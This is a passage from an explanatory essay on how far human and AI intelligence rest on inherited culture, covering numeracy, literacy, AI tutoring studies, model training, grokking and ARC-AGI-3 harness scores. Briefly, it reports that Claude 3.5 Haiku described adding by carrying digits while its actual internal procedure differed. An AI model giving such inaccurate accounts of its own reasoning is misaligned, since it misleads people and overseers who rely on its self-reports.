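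The men with aphasia had learned arithmetic at school, in words, and had practised it for decades, so their performance can't show what growing up without language does. They could also still use numerals, an inherited notation that can replace spoken numbers on paper. Their performance is therefore compatible with the homesigners' difficulties. People seem to need to learn a counting system from someone else, in language or by some other means, but once they have practised it, they can do a good deal of arithmetic with very little language left.

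### Whether language is for communication or thought

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) combines the evidence from aphasia with brain scans. The brain areas that respond when people understand or produce sentences respond little when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people also have fluent language but serious difficulty with reasoning, so each ability can exist without the other. According to MIT News, Fedorenko adds that languages have features that help listeners recover the meaning despite noise or lapses of attention. Such features would be pointless if people used language mainly to think to themselves.

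Others still see a larger role for language in thought. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He bases his argument on linguistic theory and aesthetics rather than on studies of patients. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* raises the more practical objection that tests without words may still require language. For example, someone who arranges pictures to tell a story may be telling it to herself. In 2010 the neuropsychologist Juliana Baldo and her colleagues found that stroke patients with aphasia had more trouble with matrix puzzles that require combining several relations than with those that only require matching a pattern.

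The strong evidence for separate brain systems makes it very hard to defend the idea that all thought is inner speech, but it does not make language less important to human intelligence. Medical Xpress (2024) reports the researchers' conclusion that language is a powerful tool for transmitting knowledge but does not give rise to human cognition. That may be true of the capacity to think, but the number studies suggest that some of what people can think about does depend on language. For example, people who were never taught a counting system can reason, but they cannot reliably tell 14 knocks from 15.

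### Calculating with an imaginary abacus

People can also learn to think with a tool without having it in front of them. A Japanese abacus has a column of beads for each digit, with one bead worth five and four worth one. To show 347, the user moves three one-beads in the hundreds column, four in the tens, and the five-bead and two one-beads in the units. Children in parts of Asia practise on a real abacus until they can picture it and calculate by moving imaginary beads.

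In a 2012 study, Michael Frank and David Barner tested children in India who had learned to calculate by picturing an abacus. The children seemed to remember the abacus as an image, column by column. Doing a verbal task at the same time hardly affected their arithmetic, though it badly disrupted other people's. This supports Spaepen and colleagues' suggestion that exact number does not depend on words. The children still relied on inherited knowledge, since other people had invented the abacus and taught them to use it.

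The mental abacus improves calculation without improving memory in general. In 1983 Giyoo Hatano and Keiko Osawa tested three Japanese experts in the method who could repeat back about 15 digits, roughly twice as many as most people. With letters or the names of fruit, the experts were no better than average. Barner, Frank and others later ran a three-year trial with 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged five to seven at the start. Those randomly assigned to learn the mental abacus became better at arithmetic than those given extra conventional lessons, but their working memory did not improve. The children who began with better spatial memory gained most from the training, so the gain can't be divided neatly between the inherited method and the children's own ability.

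### What reading changes

Learning to read changes how people hear their own language. In 1979 the psychologist José Morais and his colleagues asked adults in Portugal to remove the first sound from a made-up word, or to add one. Adults who had never learned to read succeeded about 19 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for adults from similar backgrounds who had learned late in life. The non-readers spoke and understood Portuguese well, but without an alphabet they had had little reason to think of speech as a string of separate sounds.

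Broader claims about literacy have not held up as well. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. When he asked what colour the bears there were, some who could not read refused to answer because they had never been there. Luria thought that reading and collective work had taught other villagers to reason from the words alone. But the villagers who could read had also been to school, so he could not tell whether literacy or schooling had made the difference.

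Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the effects of literacy separately from those of schooling among the Vai of Liberia, who learn their own script from friends and relatives, outside school. In a 1981 book, they reported that knowing the Vai script did little for performance on logic problems. Schooling helped more, mainly with explaining an answer. Literacy in the Vai script helped with tasks similar to what people used it for, such as giving clear instructions to someone who was not there, much as in a letter.

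People who have not been to school can reason from unfamiliar premises if the question invites it. In 2005, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris found that unschooled Brazilian adults solved such problems more accurately when the problems were set on a distant planet. Luria's villagers may have been unwilling to vouch for a stranger's claims about bears, rather than unable to draw the conclusion.

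Literacy probably adds more to what a society can know than to how well each reader reasons. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, argue that writing made possible worldwide communities of knowledge, in which everyone relies on a vast amount they don't know themselves. For example, a surgeon can use the results of a trial run by people she has never met.

### Mistaking shared knowledge for one's own

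People are often unaware of how much they rely on others' knowledge. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. The participants then tried to explain some of the devices step by step and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because they found they could not explain what they thought they understood. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for procedures, such as how to cook a dish, and for facts, such as the capitals of countries.

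One cause may be that people can usually look at a working device. Someone looking at a bicycle can see where the chain goes and may assume she already knew. In 2006 the psychologist Rebecca Lawson found that many people drew bicycles that could not work. Some ran the chain around both wheels, and others joined the wheels with a rigid frame, so the rider could not steer.

Another cause is that people confuse what others know with what they know themselves. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented discoveries, such as a rock that glows, and asked how well they understood them. People rated their own understanding higher when they were told that scientists could explain the discovery, even though they weren't given the explanation. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite similar results from China as well as the United States, and take them as a sign that people implicitly recognise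 they belong to a collective brain.

The illusion is a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much of their ability is their own. This applies to fieldwork too, since a craftsman who says he understands his bow may be no more accurate than a commuter who says she understands her bicycle. But a low score for explanation can underestimate what people know. A good cyclist who draws the frame wrongly can still ride, and may notice at once if something is wrong with the brakes.

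### When the AI is taken away

Researchers have a new way to study people with and without access to some of this inherited knowledge, which is to let them use an AI system and then remove it. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. They then took an exam without help.

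| Aid during practice | Score in practice, compared with no AI | Score in the exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127 per cent higher | about the same |

Many students with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the answers, so their practice scores reflected its help as well as their own ability, and only the exam measured what they had learned. The version with hints avoided the harm, but the large advantage its users had during practice disappeared in the exam.

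Adults can also learn less when they use AI while picking up a new skill. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, taken without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations might have been more curious and learned more anyway.

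These students and programmers failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they already had. The best-known evidence of loss comes from four clinics in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors found at least one growth that might turn cancerous in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards when they worked without the AI. All of the doctors were experienced. But the researchers did not assign patients or dates at random, and the doctors were doing more colonoscopies than before, so a different mix of patients or tiredness could explain some of the fall.

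An AI aid is like Otto's notebook in that its owner is less capable without it, and people may reasonably accept this if the aid is always at hand. Whether they keep any of the ability depends on what they practise. The Indian children could calculate without an abacus because in their lessons they had to put it away and picture the beads. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot could finish their practice without solving any problems themselves.

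## What AI models learn from human text

The homesigners in Nicaragua had human brains but no inherited method of counting. A language model is closer to the opposite case. Its developers train it on much of what people have written, including textbooks, recipes and arguments about football, but it has no human brain, body or childhood. It belongs near the top right corner of the earlier table of ability and culture, with the apes raised in human homes, though it has absorbed far more human culture than any ape.

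If a model learns an ability from text alone, that ability does not require a human brain, and the text must contain much of what the ability requires. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have needed a body, some feature of human brains, or know-how that nobody has written down. A model's abilities also don't come from culture alone. Engineers design its network and training procedure, which give it a general capacity to learn that text does not supply.

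### How developers train a model

A language model starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers with random values. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The best pet is a", which might continue with "dog" or "cat". If the next word in the text is "dog" and the network gave it a probability of 20 per cent, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

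Pretraining gives a model most of its human knowledge. The model learns methods as well as facts, because being able to do a sum helps it predict the last line of a worked example. But the resulting model only continues text, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question, as exams often do.

Developers therefore train the model further on examples of good answers, many of them written by people. People also rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. According to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), tens of thousands of people do this rating. The examples and ratings mainly pass on human judgement about what makes an answer useful.

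The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to how well each attempt worked. Developers choose problems with answers that a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass certain tests. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, writing out its working each time, and 3 reach the right answer, training makes the steps in those 3 more likely and the steps in the other 13 less likely. The model learns from its own attempts, so nobody needs to have written the successful working beforehand. But people still supply most of the problems and the ways of checking answers, and the model would rarely succeed without the methods it learned from text.

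In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had applied reinforcement learning to a model that had learned to predict text, without first training it on examples of good answers. The model's score on an American mathematics contest for school pupils rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how much of such a gain is new ability. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that the original models, given hundreds of tries at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries on average has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so training might only make rare successes common. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported the same year that, after longer training, a model solved some problems that the original model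 had failed on every try. AI systems have since proved theorems that no human had proved, so at least those proofs were not in the text they learned from.

### Defining the two intelligences by computation

One proposal from 2025 applies the terms crystallised and fluid intelligence to AI systems. It defines crystallised intelligence as how well a system performs when it uses very little computation to answer, such as a single pass through its network, and fluid intelligence as how much better it performs when it can use all the computation available. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a network that could suggest a move immediately and a search procedure that explored what might follow. Under this proposal, the network's strength without search is AlphaGo's crystallised intelligence, and the improvement from search is its fluid intelligence.

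Researchers can use these definitions to measure both quantities in the same system. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 20 problems about makeshift tools, such as how to take a hot cake out of the oven without oven gloves. When the model had to name an object straight away, it was right about 74 per cent of the time. When prompted to assess each object first, it was right 85 per cent of the time. By the computational definitions, its crystallised intelligence on these problems was 74 and its fluid intelligence was 11.

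*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) keeps Cattell's distinction, which depends instead on whether a problem is new to the person, however long it takes. A model does much better at 347 × 957 when it writes out the steps, so under the computational definition the gain is fluid, but Cattell would call it crystallised because long multiplication is a method learned at school. If a model solves an unfamiliar puzzle in a single pass, Cattell would call that fluid, although it is crystallised under the computational definition.

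The computational definition can even give a model a negative score for fluid intelligence. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested models on Raven's matrices, the best-known test of fluid intelligence, using a multiple-choice version written in symbols instead of pictures. Turning off extended reasoning raised scores among the models that allowed it, apparently because long chains of reasoning made the models more likely to be misled by wrong options.

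The proposal helps predict what extra computation will achieve, but it does not separate inherited knowledge from new reasoning. A system may follow a textbook method line by line to produce a long answer, or answer quickly using something it worked out during training. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned Go from the rules alone, so even its instant moves were not learned from human games.

Cattell compared the knowledge and skills left by past thinking to coral. A model trained to predict text gets almost all of its knowledge and skills from people's past thinking, and reinforcement learning then adds some from the model's own attempts at problems.

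### Models as a cultural technology

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries, which gives people access to what others have worked out. They think it is a mistake to ask how intelligent a model is. They accept that such a technology can generalise a little, as when someone who knows that a short ladder reaches one shelf infers that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. But they argue that real innovation goes beyond what people already know and depends on testing ideas against the world, which learning to predict text does not involve.

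They tested this with problems in which the usual tool was missing. For example, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but only the teapot would work. In a separate task, participants chose the object that went best with the usual tool, and the correct answer was the ruler. Guessing would score 33 per cent on either task.

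| Percentage correct | Object that goes with the tool | Object that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85 | 96 |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73 | 59 |
| Claude | 70 | 58 |
| FLAN-T5 | 75 | 46 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 9 |

GPT-4 matched associated objects about as well as adults but was worse than children at finding a substitute. Text-davinci-003 scored 9 per cent, far below chance, as we would expect if it usually chose the ruler. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

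Gjerde and colleagues point out that GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 points, less than the 10.5 points by which the children trailed the adults, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate. They wrote new problems that could not have been in the training text and added a second misleading object to each. On these problems, GPT-4o, released a year after GPT-4, matched 100 British adults when it could reason first. To replace a hammer with a saucepan, the model has to pick out the properties that matter, such as weight and a hard flat surface. It presumably learned from text that saucepans are heavy, but it came up with the combination itself. Henrich and Muthukrishna think most human inventions are recombinations too.

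Still, a problem described in words is easier to solve because someone has already noticed and named the relevant objects. *PhysToolBench* (2025) used pictures, and asked models to choose tools, judge whether a tool was still usable, and improvise one from the objects available. The best models scored at most 63 per cent, compared with over 90 per cent for people. Choosing a tool from a list is also easier than inventing one. A four-year-old who picks the teapot from three objects might never have thought of it in a kitchen full of other things. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how models find tools, notes that children can learn to use a tool from a demonstration years before they can invent a similar one.

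*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, describes a second experiment, which required learning how an entirely new machine worked. The machine lit up when certain blocks, called blickets, were on it. Sometimes one block was enough, and sometimes a combination was needed. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. The researchers then described the children's trials to several language models, which struggled to say which blocks were blickets. But those models are now several generations old. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does very well on a test that requires it to explore unfamiliar environments and infer their goals, so the early failures do not show a permanent limit.

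Farrell and colleagues, who include Gopnik, extend the argument from culture to social institutions. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows all of it, and a model similarly summarises what millions of people have written. In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. They add that models should be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data. *AI as Social Technology*, which Farrell and Shalizi published in 2026, restates this view and calls it a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents.

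The argument is persuasive about where a model's content comes from, but most of what an educated person knows also came from others. The more important claim is that models have no process for finding out what is true. Yiu and colleagues count reinforcement learning as such a process, because a system that acts and observes the results can correct its mistakes. Developers now train language models this way on mathematics and programming, so by this criterion the models are partly innovators, at least where a computer can check the answer. The comparison with a library is stronger in subjects like history or politics, where a computer usually can't check it.

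### How a small network learned to add

A neural network can learn a general procedure from examples, which is one reply to some critics' comparison of language models to a gigantic look-up table. Such a table contains only the answers someone has put into it, and Adams and Aizawa refuse to call it a mind. The best-understood case of a network learning a general procedure is a very small one that learned to add.

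In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on a kind of clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37, which is 150 − 113. They trained the network on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and gave it only the numbers and the answers, with no explanation of addition.

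At first the network memorised the training sums. It soon got every one of them right but failed on nearly all the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get almost all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The researchers then examined the network's internal numbers to work out what it was doing. The network turned each number it was given into an angle and added the angles. In the simplest version, each hour is 360/113, or about 3.186 degrees. The number 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3 degrees, and they add up to 477.9 degrees. Taking away a full turn leaves 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37.

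The network represented each angle by its sine and cosine and combined them using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then scored each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and the angle for *c*. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the difference is zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

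With a single clock, though, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network avoided this by using five clocks, whose hands turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic angle for each hour. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the first clock, where the right answer scores 1, but −0.99 on the second. If all five clocks count equally, its total is only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

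Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing frequencies from the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent improved it slightly. They also found that the circuit for the general method had formed gradually while the network still seemed to be only memorising. The sudden improvement came later, as the training procedure's penalty on large internal numbers removed the memorised answers. Without a penalty of this kind, the network did not switch from memorising to the general method.

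*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that similar networks learn clock multiplication by turning it into addition, much as the clerk did with his logarithms. On a clock with 7 hours, multiplying repeatedly by 3 gives the sequence 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their positions, second and fourth, and look up the sixth number, which is 1. This is correct because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Mathematicians already knew this method, but the networks learned it from only problems and their answers.

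These networks are tiny and were trained on one task without any human text, so they show only that training on examples can produce a general method. Training does not always produce the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits. A network trained on nearly a third of all possible cases also has an easier task than a model given a question unlike any in its training.

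In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in a full-sized language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they traced how it added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the units and carrying the one. It had apparently learned that explanation from human text, but developed the procedure it actually used on its own during training.

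Models use some general procedures, but Beckmann and Queloz conclude that they also memorise passages word for word and rely on shallow correlations, sometimes alongside a more general method for the same task. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether a model used a method that would work on the next problem. Similarly, a child who says "forty-nine" when she sees 7 × 7 may have memorised the answer or worked it out.

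### Scores on separate abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities, which are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence. The paper scores models out of 10 on each ability, for a total out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
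| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored as we would expect of a system that had mainly learned from text. It earned 18 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 9 of the 70 for everything else. By 2025, GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 and 28 of the 70. The score for on-the-spot reasoning, the ability closest to fluid intelligence, rose by 7 points, while the score for general knowledge rose by 1. Part of the overall gain came simply from added support for images and audio, which AI Frontiers lists among the main improvements.

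The total depends on giving every ability equal weight. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to a simple average because a high score on one ability can hide a severe weakness in another. If we multiplied the ten scores together instead, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would make its total zero. Neither method is obviously right. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories and needed care for the rest of his life, yet he scored 112 on an IQ test in 1955.

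The score of zero applies to the model alone. Developers usually run a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, notes and memory during a task. A model that consults its notes is much like Otto with his notebook, so its memory score depends partly on whether those notes count as its memory.

These scores are now out of date, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer studies use different tests. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities in several systems, and two of Google's Gemini 3 models scored highest overall. Language, knowledge of facts and social understanding were among the strongest abilities in most systems. Planning, reasoning about how to use things, and object permanence (knowing that a hidden object still exists) were among the weakest.

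This is nearly the reverse of the results for apes, who matched two-year-old children on physical tasks but fell far behind on social ones. People write a lot about what other people think, but much less about physical facts such as a cup staying in the cupboard when the door is shut. The order of the models' abilities may therefore reflect what people bother to write down. It may also reflect the tests, since social problems usually lose less than spatial ones when put into words.

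Haznitrama and colleagues compared models with people on text and picture versions of the same tasks. On text, the best models matched or exceeded people. In the symbolic version of Raven's matrices, nine people averaged 43 per cent on multiple-choice questions and GPT-5 scored 54. But people did much better with pictures than with text, averaging 81 per cent in an earlier study, while the models generally did worse.

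In another task, participants searched boxes for hidden tokens and had to avoid boxes they had already ruled out. People did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record, and several still did very badly on the harder picture version. Adding a written description raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1, although the description only repeated information already in the pictures. The human groups had only 9 to 11 people, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that a model and a person can get the same score for different reasons.

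Brain recordings are compatible with this. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people and eight models to complete sequences of pictures or words that followed patterns such as ABCDDCBA. The three largest models were nearly as accurate as people. Patterns that the models represented in similar ways also tended to produce similar electrical activity at the front of people's heads. Yet the patterns that were hard for one of the most accurate models were quite different from those that were hard for people. Pinier and colleagues say the resemblance does not establish that people and models reason by the same mechanisms.

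Scores on human tests can mean something different for models, a problem Cattell did not face. A large vocabulary is evidence that a person learns quickly, because most people in a society hear roughly comparable amounts of language, but it is not evidence that a model does, because the model has processed more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing each system with a sample of people on ten separate faculties, which would at least show where the two differ. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell considers AI an "alien intelligence" and recommends adapting the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals.

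### How much language a child hears

The amount of speech children hear varies widely between families, but 15,000 words a day is a plausible figure, and at that rate a child will have heard about 55 million words by the age of ten. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 200,000 times as much. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, some of them from text that earlier models had written.

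Comparing the amount of text models train on with the amount of language children hear exaggerates how inefficient models are, because models learn far more than any child does, including dozens of languages and a good deal of law and chemistry. Learning grammar alone takes much less text. Since 2023 researchers have run a contest called BabyLM, in which entrants train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the early teens. The best entry in the first year told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as well as a model trained on trillions of words, though it was trained on the same text many times over. The language a child hears therefore contains enough information for a system without a human brain to learn most of the grammar. Nobody has used the same amount of text to train a model with a ten-year-old's general ability to reason.

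Children also learn by seeing, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through her eyes as the largest language models had received as text. But much of that visual data is repetitive, and children born blind learn to speak and reason well, so the quantity of it can't be the main explanation.

The quality of a child's experience may matter more than the amount. A parent names the dog while the child is looking at it, and the child can point at the next animal and wait for its name. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* argues that gesture and a sense of what speakers mean help children build up grammar, and that these abilities are remarkably mature by age three. A model learning to predict text has no such social setting, as *Social Learning through Interactions with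 Other Agents* (2024) points out. A textbook author gives the same kind of help as the parent by putting easy examples first, which is partly why pupils need so few words to learn a subject.

Evolution also gives children a start that a network of random numbers lacks. It can't have supplied much detailed knowledge, because the human genome, at about three billion letters, would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the text used to train Llama 3 would fill tens of thousands of gigabytes. But a genome could easily specify the few things that Heyes credits to it, such as better general learning. The large gap in data between children and models suggests that people contribute something substantial of their own when they learn, even if nearly all the facts and methods they learn came from others.

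## How AI models do on problems their training text does not answer

When a language model answers a hard question, it may have reasoned well, or the answer may have been in the trillions of words it trained on. The obvious way to find out is to give it new problems. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the computer scientist François Chollet used this idea to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task means little by itself, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough knowledge or practice.

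### Learning from very little

Without its technical details, Chollet's formula is

intelligence = difficulty of the new tasks mastered / (prior knowledge + practice),

with every quantity measured in units of information. Suppose, as an invented example, that two people learn a card game worth 60 units to the same standard. One has never played cards. She starts with 5 units of relevant knowledge and gains 10 from practice, so she scores 60/15, or 4. The other knows several similar games, which gives him 25 units, and he needs only 5 more from practice. He learns faster but scores 60/30, or 2, because he already had most of what he needed.

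The definition therefore leaves out cultural inheritance on purpose. A woman who knows long multiplication gets credit only for how quickly she learned it. Scores based on this definition measure something close to fluid intelligence and can't show how much knowledge contributes to solving problems.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real person or model. Chollet instead designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that needs only knowledge he expected everyone to have. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the test-taker has to apply the same change to a new grid.

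In an invented puzzle of this kind, the first grid has a square outline of blue cells around one black cell, which turns yellow. In the second pair, an oblong outline surrounds two black cells, which turn red. Beside it is an outline with a gap in one side, and the cell inside stays black. So far, the rule might be that closed squares fill with yellow and closed oblongs with red. The third pair rules this out, because a square outline around four black cells fills with red. The colour must depend on how many cells are inside. The test grid has one outline with a gap and a closed square around sixteen black cells, so the answer leaves the first alone and fills the second with red. (This is right whether the rule for red is "more than one cell" or "an even number of cells".)

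The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, says in its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version. They take about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025 whose puzzles combine several rules.

ARC puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and that a closed shape has an inside. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* includes counting among these near-universal ideas. But the Pirahã and the Nicaraguan homesigners could not reliably keep track of more than a few objects, so a puzzle that requires counting to seven tests a technique learned from a culture. Like Raven's matrices, ARC puzzles may also reward a habit taught in schools, that of looking for rules in meaningless shapes.

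### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of short computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, so that the player can learn how the game works. At least five harder levels follow, in which the player has to combine what they have learned so far. The designers excluded numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the test.

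The score for a level depends on how many actions a player uses compared with a human baseline, which comes from people playing the same game for the first time. The baseline is divided by the player's number of actions and the result is squared, so a model that uses 80 actions on a level with a baseline of 40 scores 25 per cent. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved many levels but used more actions than people did.

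This is also why people can solve every game without scoring 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Someone who used about 44 per cent more actions than the baseline on every level would get that score.

ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent. Scores then rose quickly:

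| Reported in 2026 | Model | Score in the standard harness (%) | Score in the developer's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

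Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two models had played in different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8, which is still a large rise for two months.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December scores and the results of the foundation's yearly competition, announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the part that uses the older grid puzzles with 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous winner. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the puzzles were hidden and that his system ran offline, so it could not look anything up.

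### Whether kept reasoning is a notebook

The two harnesses differ in how much of its earlier reasoning the model has available when it chooses a move. The standard one discards the private reasoning behind each move, so the model can carry forward only the notes it has chosen to write. OpenAI's harness keeps the earlier reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long. Astra did better with OpenAI's harness, and the whole test cost less, $18,817 compared with $26,098, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

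The chosen notes are much like Otto's notebook, because at each move Astra had to guess what it would need later, when it would no longer have the reasoning behind its conclusions. Kept reasoning is also text that software stores outside the network, so physically it is a notebook too, but it works more like ordinary memory. The model doesn't choose what to keep or when to look it up, and OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. Even within a single answer, a model builds each sentence on the ones it has already written. Deleting its reasoning after every move leaves it rather like Henry Molaison, with amnesia and only a notepad to make up for it.

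Astra produced the kept reasoning itself during the game, without being given the rules. The 37-point difference therefore measures the benefit of remembering one's own discoveries rather than inheriting other people's.

Some of the benefit may not come from reasoning. Constantin reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none. There should have been little private reasoning to keep, so a fuller record of the game probably helped as well. But in the standard harness, lowering the effort from maximum to medium reduced the score from 62.7 to 38.6 per cent, probably because the model was using much of its effort to work out the same rules again at every move. OpenAI saw this in Sol, which spent less time reasoning before each move once it had access to its earlier reasoning.

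Other harnesses supply a method as well as a memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made models proceed as a physicist might. The model has to decide which cells form objects, write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and only then plan its moves. This gives three results for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games:

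| What the harness provided | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Brief notes and recent moves | 13.3 |
| Earlier reasoning, kept and summarised | 38.3 |
| A method for finding and testing the rules | 95.4 |

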